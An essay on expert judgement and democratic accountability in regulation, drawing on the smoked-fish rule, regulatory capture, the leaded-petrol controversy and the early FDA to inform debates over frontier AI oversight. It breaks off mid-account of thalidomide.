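# Expert judgement and democratic accountability: what twentieth-century regulators suggest for overseeing AI

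## How agencies use experts and answer to the public

The administrative state is the body of agencies that make and enforce detailed rules under powers granted by a legislature. In the United States, their officials decide how much radiation a power plant may release, which medicines a pharmacy may sell and what tests a new aircraft must pass. Voters don't elect these officials, but they do elect the president, who appoints most agency heads, and the legislators, who grant agencies their powers through what lawyers call delegation. Twentieth-century governments tried many ways to get expert judgement from agencies while keeping them answerable to the public, with mixed results. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises the problem again, and many of the people who understand the technology best work for the companies that sell it.

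Legislatures delegate because members have little time, most have no technical training, and statutes are slow to change when the facts do. Railway rates were an early American case. Courts could settle a dispute over a single charge, but whole rate schedules, as *Administrative Law and the Courts* (1938) recounts, could determine whether a carrier, a community or an industry prospered or failed. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to oversee them. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that Congress would have to rebuild itself to do all the work its agencies now do, and that this would undermine its purpose as a representative body. The Supreme Court requires a statute to contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and requires Congress to delegate explicitly on what the Court calls major questions, those of great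 significance.

### One rule, from statute to courtroom

In 1960 and 1963 several Americans contracted botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, from vacuum-packed smoked whitefish. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 bans food prepared under insanitary conditions that may make it harmful, and it lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) write regulations to enforce the ban, but it contains no specific rules for smoking fish. The agency's staff wrote a rule under which processors would have to heat every fish to at least 180°F (82°C) for thirty minutes, or to 150°F if the fish was saltier.

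At the drafting stage an agency can also consult an advisory committee, a group of outside experts that advises but does not decide. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the agency to file a charter stating the committee's purpose, announce meetings in advance, hold them in public apart from certain exceptions, let outsiders submit statements, and keep the minutes and papers open to inspection. The members must represent a fair balance of viewpoints, and neither the appointing official nor any special interest may improperly influence their advice. A committee normally lapses after two years unless the government renews it.

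The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs the next step, notice and comment. An agency must publish its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, let anyone send in written data and arguments, consider them, and publish with the final rule a concise statement of its basis and purpose. It must then usually wait thirty days before the rule takes effect. An agency can skip the procedure if it shows good cause, and statements of how it interprets existing law are exempt. The Act also covers formal hearings in individual cases, where the parties can present evidence and the agency must base its decision on the hearing record. People harmed by an agency's action can sue, and judges must set aside action that is arbitrary or unlawful.

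The FDA proposed its fish rule in 1969. A commenter objected that the heat it required would destroy smoked whitefish as a commercial product. The agency issued the rule in 1970 without answering the objection or disclosing the scientific data it had relied on. It later took a processor, Nova Scotia Food Products, to court, and in 1977 the appeals judges refused to enforce the rule for whitefish. Without claiming to know the right temperature, they held that processors could not comment usefully on evidence they had never seen, and that the agency should have answered an objection this serious. Caputo, who cites the case, concludes more generally that judges who cannot assess a technical decision can still check whether the agency gave its real reasons and considered the whole record. Courts have changed their minds more than once about how closely judges should look.

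### The case for leaving it to experts

Woodrow Wilson, a political scientist long before he was president, made the classic American argument for professional administration in *The Study of Administration* (1887). He argued that administration lies outside politics. Politicians should set the tasks but not interfere with the offices that carry them out, and the public should act as "authoritative critic". He thought self-government does not require citizens to have a hand in everything, just as housekeeping does not require cooking one's own dinner, and that the cook needs wide discretion over the fires and ovens.

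Wilson thought accountability depended on this discretion. He argued that if a statute divides power among many officials, nobody can tell whom to blame and each official can become idle unnoticed, whereas the public can watch a single department head who holds that power. He also foresaw the objection that trained officials with secure jobs would become a caste. He answered that they would keep those jobs only during good behaviour, which meant steady loyalty to the government's policy, and that statesmen directly responsible to public opinion would make that policy.

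James Landis went further. He had helped design the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock markets, and had served on it before becoming dean of Harvard Law School. In lectures at Yale in 1938, published as *The Administrative Process*, he called administration "our generation's answer to the inadequacy of the judicial and the legislative processes". He argued that specialised staff could learn an industry better than any judge could, and that an agency that wrote rules, enforced them and decided cases could use what it learned in one task to do the others better. He wanted more agencies, each with a narrower field, and he wanted them to be independent because professional standards elsewhere had sometimes suffered "at the hands of political superiors". A year earlier a presidential commission, the Brownlow Committee, had attacked the independent agencies as a "headless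 'fourth branch'" of government and wanted the president to control them.

Wilson and Landis agree about expertise but disagree about how much power the experts' chief should have. Wilson's expert works under a chief who answers to the voters. Landis wanted to weaken that chief's control and relied on other checks from Congress and the courts. Cuéllar (2015), in *James Landis and the Dilemmas of Administrative Government*, finds the weak point in Landis's position. Landis admitted that agencies legislate when they write regulations, so it is hard to see why they should be spared the bargains that legislators have to strike, such as softening one food-safety rule to save the rest of a programme from its opponents. Landis also said little about the tunnel vision that specialists can develop. By 1960, when he advised President-elect Kennedy on the regulatory agencies, he had come to favour a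 stronger role for the president.

### What citizens can judge

Wilson's householder can at least taste the dinner, but the journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that citizens could judge even the results of most of what government does. *The Phantom Public* (Lippmann, 1925) described a civics textbook that listed twelve sub-problems in eleven pages on cities alone. The textbook contained no rule for deciding whether a student should spend Thursday thinking about subways in Brooklyn or the Manchurian Railway. Lippmann followed public affairs full time, and he could not keep up either.

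Lippmann distinguished insiders from outsiders by their position, not their intelligence. An insider is in a position to understand a problem and act on it. Everyone is an outsider on nearly everything, which is why, Lippmann wrote, excellent scientists and car manufacturers so often talk nonsense about politics. He concluded that outsiders should leave the merits of a question alone. They can judge, from a small sample of outward behaviour, whether the people in charge are following a settled rule or their own arbitrary desires, and support one side accordingly. The judges in the smoked-fish case applied a similar test.

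The philosopher John Dewey reviewed Lippmann's books warmly, then set out his differences in lectures he published in 1927 as *The Public and Its Problems*. He agreed that inquiry is work for experts, but argued that a class of experts cut off from ordinary life loses sight of the needs it is supposed to serve. In his comparison, the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Citizens, in his view, need to be able to judge what experts' findings mean for their common concerns, but do not need the skill to produce those findings. Dewey thought nobody could tell how well citizens would judge until inquiry and publicity had replaced secrecy and propaganda.

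Later scholars turned this into a great debate, with Lippmann as the spokesman for rule by experts. Schudson (2008), in *The “Lippmann-Dewey Debate” and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat*, shows that Lippmann never replied to Dewey, and that the experts in his scheme supply officials with facts and stay out of policy. The two men's actual disagreement was narrower. Both wanted experts to inform the responsible official, but Dewey wanted them to inform the public as well. Notice and comment provides part of what Dewey asked for, since anyone with a complaint about a proposed rule can submit it, though organised groups are far better placed to do so. Schudson also thinks that experts in a democracy seldom bully politicians and more often fail by keeping quiet in front of them, a problem that neither Lippmann nor Dewey dwelt on.

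### Questions that science can ask and not answer

Lippmann and Dewey both assumed that experts could establish the facts and leave the decisions to others. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed the nuclear laboratory at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, described a large class of questions for which this division of labour fails. He called them trans-scientific, meaning that they are questions of fact and can be stated in the language of science, but science cannot answer them.

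His leading example was radiation at very low doses. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the rate of spontaneous mutation in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, about a two-hundredth as much, should raise the rate by 0.5 per cent. Regulators needed to know whether it does, because standard-setting bodies had accepted a similar yearly dose, 170 millirems, for members of the public. Detecting so small a rise directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95 per cent confidence level, and 195 million even at 60 per cent. The required sample grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect, so a dose about thirty times larger would cut the 8 billion to about 10 million, but someone would still have to extrapolate from mice to people.

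The straight line is also an assumption. Weinberg mentioned indirect evidence that the true curve for X-rays at low doses is quadratic, but he considered it only suggestive. On a purely quadratic curve through the same 30-roentgen point, 150 millirems would add only 0.0025 per cent to the mutation rate, a two-hundredth of the linear estimate. No affordable experiment at that dose can settle which curve is right.

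A regulator setting an exposure limit still has to decide whether it would be worse to make an industry pay to prevent a harm that may not exist or to let some people fall ill because the harm has not been proved. Choosing a confidence level involves the same kind of judgement, because an agency that insists on 95 per cent confidence before it acts protects firms from false alarms but leaves the people exposed at greater risk. The limit combines evidence and value judgements in a single number, and a reader of the final rule cannot easily separate them.

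Rare disasters raise the same difficulty. Engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by tracing the chains of failure they could imagine and combining the known failure rates of the parts. They got figures of around one in ten million per reactor per year. Checking this by observation would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, just long enough to expect a single accident. It is also impossible to prove that the list of chains is complete.

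Weinberg wanted ordinary scientific criticism to settle whatever it could. The questions it couldn't settle, which he called trans-scientific, would go to hearings with opposing witnesses and cross-examination, and the final choice of values would be left to politics. Scientists' special duty, in his view, was to tell the public where science ends, though he admitted that they do this badly. When John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin argued with most of the nuclear profession over low-level radiation, neither side was willing to call the question unresolvable.

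Weinberg favoured public debate, although he thought it could spread confusion and even panic. American reactors, which citizens could challenge at licensing hearings, had many safety systems, while Soviet pressurised water reactors had until recently lacked containment shells. He saw the American emphasis on safety as a gain. The contrast is weak evidence for public participation because, as he acknowledged, an influential committee of American reactor experts might explain all of it.

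Many disputes between experts are less deep than this. Mazur, in *Disputes Between Experts*, points out that some concern questions that research could answer but has not. An agency can get those answered, but much depends on who does the research, and in many industries it is done by the firm whose product is in question.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator persistently favours the industry it oversees over the public interest. An agency that sides with a company in one dispute is not necessarily captured, because it may only be following the evidence.

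The economist George Stigler gave the best-known explanation of regulatory capture in 1971. In his theory, as summarised in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), firms with concentrated stakes have stronger reasons to influence the rules than consumers whose stakes are spread thin. Suppose a regulation moves 50 million dollars a year from ten million customers to one company. Each customer loses five dollars, too little to justify following the rulemaking, while the company gains enough to pay lawyers to follow it full time. Stigler thought regulation predictably led to capture. That seems too strong as a general law, because in the 1970s and after, the US government deregulated airlines and trucking over the protests of many firms that the old rules had protected.

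The political scientist Marver Bernstein had offered an explanation based on age in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), which gave regulatory commissions a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. Public anger produces a statute and a zealous but inexperienced agency. Then the anger fades, the reformers move on to other causes, and the commissioners are left hearing every week from the people they regulate. By old age the commission mostly protects the industry's settled position. Many officials would recognise this drift, but Bernstein's cycle gives no timetable, and a disaster can make an old agency vigorous again.

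Neither account depends on bribery. Carvão and colleagues list other mechanisms: the industry knows more than the agency, staff move back and forth between the two, and firms influence which problems reach the agenda. An official who depends on a manufacturer for test data, and may want a job there in five years, can come to favour it without noticing. Landis faced more direct pressure. As chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airlines' economic regulator, he tried to block airline expansion and opposed subsidies. The industry campaigned against his reappointment, Cuéllar recounts, and President Truman declined to renominate him, so Landis's independence protected him only until his term ended.

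### The channels of accountability

An agency that drifts, or simply gets things wrong, can face correction through six main channels:

- Elections let voters replace the president and the legislators who stand behind an agency. A vote covers every issue at once, though, so it rarely carries a message about fish.
- Legislative oversight includes hearings, budgets, the confirmation of nominees and, in the last resort, a new statute. Regulated firms know this too, and the legislators who question an agency may be doing so on their behalf.
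- Courts can strike down a rule or send it back. They act only when somebody with a legal stake and enough money sues.
- Open records let journalists and rivals see what the agency saw. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 gives anyone a right to request agency papers, but it exempts trade secrets, which in a technical industry can cover much of what matters.
- Balanced committees bring in outside experts who disagree with each other. Balance is hard to achieve where most of the specialists have worked for the industry.
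- Dismissal is the quickest. A president can remove the head of an ordinary executive agency at will, whereas the statutes for independent commissions allow it only for stated causes.

Making agencies more accountable can weaken the expertise that delegation was meant to secure. A president with the power to dismiss a regulator captured by industry can also dismiss one who is merely inconvenient, which is why Landis argued that agencies should be independent.

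A regulator of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, would have to make judgements of this mixed kind. It would have to decide how much computing power or which abilities should bring a model under the rules, what tests count as evidence of danger and who may run them, how likely a catastrophe is when there is no record of past ones, and how much risk the public should bear for the sake of the benefits. Caputo suggests that people should set the critical risk thresholds themselves, or closely supervise any AI system that helps to set them, because human lives depend on these thresholds.

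## Leaded petrol and evidence supplied by its makers

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead, an oily lead compound, would stop a gallon of petrol from knocking, the uncontrolled burning that rattles an engine and limits its power. Treating a gallon cost a penny. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, and for most of the next forty years the companies that profited from it paid for nearly all the research on its safety. Doctors already knew that lead was a poison, but not how much of it people would absorb from exhaust fumes or what small doses would do over decades. Much of the research on these questions could have started in 1925, unlike Weinberg's experiment, which would have needed 8 billion mice.

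### Bayway and the Bureau of Mines

In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor who worked with the US Public Health Service, warned the service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The director of the division that could have tested this objected that testing might take a year, and recommended getting the data from industry. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, who headed the service, then asked the chemical company DuPont whether anyone had considered public health. Thomas Midgley, who led General Motors' work on leaded petrol, replied that the question had received very serious consideration but that he had no experimental data.

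The U.S. Public Health Service had no money for its own study, as Cumming explained in remarks printed in its *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). The federal Bureau of Mines did the work, and General Motors paid for it. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, used archives to trace how the terms tightened. The first agreement, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to publish its final conclusions. By June 1924 it had to submit manuscripts to the company for "comment and criticism". Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had just set up to sell the additive, had the word "approval" added, which gave it a veto over a government study. The bureau's staff avoided writing "lead" in their letters, in case the letters reached the newspapers.

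In the last week of October 1924, five of the 49 people who made tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey died, and another 35 had tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines released preliminary findings that leaded petrol posed no danger to the public. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, pointed out that the bureau had tested exhaust gas on animals in well-ventilated cages and had not let lead dust build up (Kovarik, 2005, *Ethyl*). New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned the fuel, and the Ethyl Corporation suspended distribution on 5 May 1925.

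### The conference and the 252 men

Cumming called a conference in Washington for 20 May. He opened it by saying no federal law gave his service authority over the sale of such a substance, even if it proved harmful. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicting a month before the conference that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. Henderson wanted manufacturers to prove such a product harmless before they sold it. Most of the public health officials present thought it unfair to ban the fuel without proof of harm.

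The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts to investigate at public expense and report, if possible, by the following January. They looked for people who had already used the fuel for a long time, and found them in south-western Ohio. Their report, in the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), covers 252 men:

- 36 drivers for the city of Dayton, whose cars ran on ordinary petrol
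- 77 drivers for a Dayton utility that had used only leaded petrol since July 1923
- 21 garage and filling-station workers who handled ordinary petrol
- 57 who did the same work with leaded petrol
- 61 men from two plants with a known lead-dust hazard, included to check that the tests could detect lead at all.

The design was good for its time. Each man got a random number, and the doctors and laboratory staff who examined him did not know his group. Both groups of drivers had almost identical amounts of lead in their faeces, and 12 per cent of each group had clearly stippled red blood cells, a sign of lead absorption. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol had somewhat more of both signs than those who did not. Fifteen per cent of the workers who handled it excreted more than 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram of ash, compared with more than 80 per cent of the men from the dusty plants. The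 doctors found no clear symptoms of lead poisoning in anyone who drove on leaded petrol or handled it.

Typical exposure was only about two years, however, and the sample was small. Even if the fuel poisoned one man in a hundred within that time, there was roughly a one-in-four chance that none of the 134 exposed men would show it. The study included no women or children. The men in the comparison groups who used ordinary petrol had also absorbed lead, from a source the committee could not identify. The committee also used a figure from Ethyl in its reasoning about the general public. According to Kovarik, one member estimated street exposure from a company test in which 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine, and independent measurements in the 1960s found far more lead in city air than he had predicted.

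The committee concluded in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, as long as the fuel was properly regulated. It added that longer experience might show that even the slight storage of lead it had seen caused chronic disease. It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and that Congress should pay to continue it. The service drafted model regulations for the states, including a cap on the lead content, but the government never carried out the follow-up. The committee's conclusion was defensible on the evidence available in seven months, but it was provisional, and treating it as final was the worse mistake.

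### Kehoe's rule

Ethyl's medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, took over the research. He argued that because the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry rather than the public should pay for more studies, under the service's supervision. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, reports that the lead industry built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid for most of his research. It also paid his salary, except for one dollar a year from the university. Kehoe boasted that his laboratory was the only source of new information on public health standards for lead.

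At the 1925 conference he had promised that Ethyl would stop selling the additive as soon as anybody showed an actual hazard, but said that nobody should discard something so useful on the basis of opinion. Many honest officials agreed with this position, which sounds reasonable, but no law made the promise binding. The effects of a slow poison take decades to appear, and sales continued in the meantime, while the people best placed to look for harm worked for the seller. Nriagu, drawing on the historian Alan Loeb's work, points out that Ethyl did well either way, since the company was right if lead was harmless, and otherwise the public bore the harm until someone could prove it.

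Kehoe held that lead in the body was natural, that people excreted about as much as they took in, and that it did not harm adults below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). His laboratory fed volunteers measured doses of lead to establish this threshold. The experiments could detect visible illness in adults, but not the loss of a few IQ points in a child.

The companies also claimed that they had no substitute for lead, although Kovarik shows that they knew of some. Midgley had reported in 1922 that alcohol and benzene reduced knocking, and Standard Oil sold a benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington. The alternatives might not all have been as cheap or as safe (benzene causes leukaemia), but the conference left them off its agenda, and the 1926 committee judged leaded petrol without comparing it with anything else.

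### Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), came across the problem by accident while estimating the age of the Earth from the ratios of lead isotopes in meteorites. Lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples, so he built an unusually clean laboratory to keep it out. He realised that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for a natural background. According to Caltech, he published an estimate in 1965 that the average American carried up to 100 times as much lead as people before industry, a condition he called "severe chronic lead insult". Kehoe had compared contaminated people with one another, and Patterson argued that the lead levels typical of such people were not necessarily natural.

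Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. At Senate hearings in 1966, he testified that his research had definitively cleared leaded petrol, while Patterson attacked health agencies for relying on industry to tell them whether the public was in danger. Patterson lost research funding over this. Later work on polar ice and ocean sediments confirmed that most of the lead in recent layers came from human activity. This established that people were exposed to lead, but not that ordinary exposure made anyone ill.

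### "Will endanger"

The Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency proposed limits on lead in 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recalls that EPA officials thought the law did not require irrefutable evidence of harm, and had trouble finding scientists who would support them in public. Under the final rule of 1973, refiners had to cut the average lead content of their petrol in steps, from about 2.2 grams a gallon to 1.7 in 1975 and 0.5 by 1979. Separately, the agency required filling stations to stock unleaded petrol, because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers planned to fit to meet other pollution limits.

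Ethyl and DuPont sued, relying partly on a survey of seven cities that had found no consistent relation between lead in the air and lead in people's blood. A panel of three judges ruled for the companies, but in 1976 the full federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision by five to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*.

Judge J. Skelly Wright's majority opinion depended on the meaning of "endanger". A hurricane endangers a town even if it veers away, so a law against endangering people must allow action before anyone is hurt. Wright treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of grave harm could justify a rule, as could a large chance of lesser harm. The agency could draw on incomplete studies, trends and theoretical projections, provided it reasoned from them sensibly and did not act on hunches. It had to show only that petrol added significantly to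 the lead people already took in from food, water and paint, not that petrol alone would poison them.

Congress endorsed this reading in 1977 by changing the test to emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. But American law did not adopt precaution in every area. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a tighter workplace limit on benzene because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had not first shown that the existing limit left workers at significant risk. How early an agency can act depends heavily on the wording of the statute and on who has to produce the evidence. Under the lead rule the government still had to produce it, but the majority lightened that burden.

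### What the later evidence showed

The best-known study of low-level harm came out three years after the judgment. Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, had realised that baby teeth record past exposure to lead, whereas blood mainly reflects recent weeks. His team collected teeth from more than 2,000 first- and second-grade pupils in two towns near Boston, then gave detailed tests to 58 children with high lead in their teeth and 100 with low lead. Doctors had not diagnosed any of these children with lead poisoning. The high-lead group averaged 102.1 on an intelligence test, against 106.6 for the low-lead group, and none of the 39 other variables examined explained the gap. Teachers, who did not know the results, also reported more distraction and disorganisation as tooth lead rose.

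The psychologist Claire Ernhart challenged the statistics, and in 1983 an expert panel convened by the EPA concluded that the study neither supported nor refuted an effect. Needleman reanalysed the data and still found the difference, and the agency's science advisers accepted the result. In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, who had both served as experts for the lead industry, accused him of scientific misconduct. Kovarik traces the idea for the misconduct inquiry to a law firm that represented Ethyl. A university hearing board cleared him of misconduct in 1992, although reviewers found errors in the paper's description of how he had selected the children. His critics were partly right about the analysis, but the finding has held up. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children from several countries and found that the loss of intelligence per microgram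 was greatest at the lowest exposures, the reverse of what Kehoe's threshold implied.

The second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey happened to sample Americans' blood while the phase-down was under way. Between 1976 and 1980 the average blood lead level fell by 37 per cent, from 14.6 to 9.2 µg/dL, closely following the fall in the lead that refiners used. Changes in the sample or in laboratory methods did not explain the decline. This was much better evidence than the seven-city survey, because researchers could follow the same national population as its exposure fell.

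In 1985 the EPA published a cost-benefit analysis of cutting lead in petrol further, to 0.1 grams a gallon from 1986. It estimated that in 1986 the cut would add about 608 million dollars to refining costs and bring 7.8 billion in benefits. Three-quarters of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in adults. The finding that lead raised blood pressure was new and disputed, and the agency did not rely on it for its decision. Type Investigations (2000) cites an EPA estimate that lead-related heart disease had been killing as many as 5,000 Americans a year. Without the blood pressure benefits, the total was about 1.9 billion dollars. Of this, 1.1 billion came from cheaper engine maintenance and better fuel economy, so by the agency's figures the cut would have saved more money than it cost even if lead had been harmless.

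### How closely judges should look

The judges who upheld the lead rule disagreed about whether they should assess the scientific evidence themselves. David Bazelon, the chief judge, thought it dangerous for technically illiterate judges to weigh mathematical and scientific evidence. He wanted courts to make agencies follow a procedure open enough for scientists and the public to find mistakes. Harold Leventhal replied that Congress had told judges to review these decisions, so they had to learn whatever science they needed. He favoured restraint, but thought judges would be abdicating their duty if they refused to examine the substance.

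Courts largely adopted Leventhal's approach, hard-look review. A court asks whether the agency examined the relevant data, considered the important aspects of the problem and gave reasons that fit the evidence, but leaves the final choice to the agency. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped judges from imposing procedures beyond those in the Administrative Procedure Act, which ruled out much of Bazelon's alternative. In 1983 it used a version of hard-look review to overturn the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags, because officials had never explain​ed why they did not simply require airbags. Agencies therefore had to justify repealing rules as well as making them. Critics say that hard-look review makes agencies spend years preparing every rule to withstand lawsuits, which favours whoever benefits from delay. But weaker review would also have made it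 easier to drop the airbag rule without an explanation.

Reviewing an agency's facts is separate from deciding what its statute means. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court considered whether a "stationary source" of pollution meant each smokestack or a whole factory. The Court found the statute ambiguous and held that, in such cases, judges should accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency in charge. It argued that agencies, unlike judges, have expertise and answer to an elected president.

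The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. They can give weight to an agency's well-reasoned view, and they must respect any discretion Congress granted it. The ruling left deference to agencies on facts in place. If the lead case came up today, judges would settle the meaning of "will endanger" on their own, much as Wright did, but would still review the agency's estimate of the risk with deference.

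This puts more weight on a statute's original wording when the technology it covers changes quickly. At the oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan used a hypothetical AI statute to argue that Congress can barely see a week ahead in the field and would want experts to fill the gaps. Congress can still arrange that by delegating expressly, for example by letting an agency define which models are dangerous enough to regulate. If it leaves a term vague, a court will define it.

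### Evidence-based AI policy

Kehoe's demand for facts before rules has a counterpart in the debate over AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety plans and held them liable for certain catastrophes. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harms from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before lawmakers adopt "highly committal" policies.

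Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Scientific uncertainty may be a good reason to postpone a ban on some use of AI, but it is a poor reason to postpone registration, risk assessments, incident reports or whistleblower protection, since these would reduce the uncertainty. They compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that none fully required independent outside assessments of frontier models, though several have passed new laws since.

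Casper and colleagues also object to the industry ties behind the 2024 essay. Five of its seventeen authors, including a Meta vice-president and founders of AI start-ups, had company ties that it did not list. The essay later acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but did not name them. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, set an uncomfortable precedent when he wrote an unsigned editorial in a public health journal vouching for leaded petrol while he was a paid consultant to Ethyl. Readers needed to know about his consultancy, although it does not tell them whether he was wrong. For the same reason, the quiz in which Casper and colleagues ask readers to tell quotations about AI from old ones about tobacco and climate change shows little, because a person with good grounds for doubt would sound much the same.

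The two camps have moved closer together on remedies. After his veto, Newsom sought advice from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the Landis scholar. Li was one of the five authors whom Casper and colleagues had criticised. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) nevertheless used the tobacco companies as a warning about firms that keep their own findings secret. It recommended more transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. It also counted modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm, on the ground that people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. Bommasani and a larger group, including all three leaders of the California report, made similar proposals in *Science* the following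 month and asked for legal protection for independent researchers who test models.

The lead case supports this programme fairly well. The 1926 committee asked for continued research, but no law obliged anybody to do it. Compulsory, publicly funded monitoring of exposure, with published results, could have shown decades earlier that lead was building up in cities. It might not have revealed the effect on children's intelligence, which took new methods to find. AI is harder to study independently in one respect. Patterson could collect ice and Needleman could collect teeth without Ethyl's permission. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, but they need the developer's permission to examine its training data or a model it uses internally.

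The strongest replies concern the harm done by false alarms. Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should add rules only once they understand the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems. In her letter, Lofgren warned of unintended consequences for American competitiveness. Histories of industrial denial also leave out false alarms. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban, and later research found that the mechanism that caused the tumours does not operate in people.

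Casper and colleagues answer that a mistaken process rule means a little extra paperwork for some companies, a risk they call "practically negligible". That is probably true of registering a model, but less obviously true of all fifteen of their proposals together, because a small developer has fewer staff to write the reports, and details of a company's security can help an attacker. They concede that ignorance can justify delaying substantive rules, where false alarms do the most harm.

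Wright's idea of danger gives a rough way to compare the two errors. A precaution is worth taking if the chance that the harm is real, multiplied by the harm it would prevent, exceeds the expense and harm it would cause. Removing lead passed this test easily because refiners had substitutes and, given the savings on maintenance, a false alarm would have cost nothing. Holding back a useful AI model could delay a medicine, with no such savings to make up for it. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can put a meaningful probability on catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, since there are no past cases to calibrate against. If they are right, nobody can do this calculation for either banning the technology or leaving it alone. Cheap, reversible measures such as incident reporting and outside testing are therefore easier to justify than either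 course.

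## The Food and Drug Administration and approval before sale

Ethyl could sell leaded petrol until somebody proved it was harmful. Since 1938, American drug makers have worked under the opposite rule, premarket approval, which bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has reviewed the evidence and agreed to the sale. Congress built the system in stages, usually after a scandal.

### From labels to trials

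The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 was mainly a labelling law. Javorsky recounts in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that government chemists tested Clark Stanley's Snake Oil Liniment in 1916 and found mostly mineral oil, and that Stanley paid a 20-dollar fine. His offence was the false label, and a maker who accurately labelled a useless or dangerous mixture faced little risk of punishment.

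In 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S. E. Massengill Company in Tennessee, made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. He dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison used as antifreeze. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, the company checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of its Elixir Sulfanilamide and sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA put nearly all its inspectors and chemists to work recovering the rest. There was no rule about drug safety, so the agency could seize the medicine only because it was called an "elixir" but didn't contain alcohol, as an elixir was supposed to.

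The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. The FDA then had 60 days to object. If it did nothing, the company could start selling.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Germany. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency that month and had helped study the elixir as a graduate student. She thought the evidence was poor and repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. After seeing a report of nerve damage in long-term users, she also asked how Merrell knew the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superiors. Late in 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected at least 10,000 children worldwide. Merrell then withdrew its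 application.

The United States had 17 known cases of birth defects from thalidomide. The 1938 law let doctors try an unapproved drug on any number of patients as long as they called it an experiment, and Merrell, the company seeking to sell thalidomide there, had already handed out tens of thousands of doses, as Tutt describes in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017).

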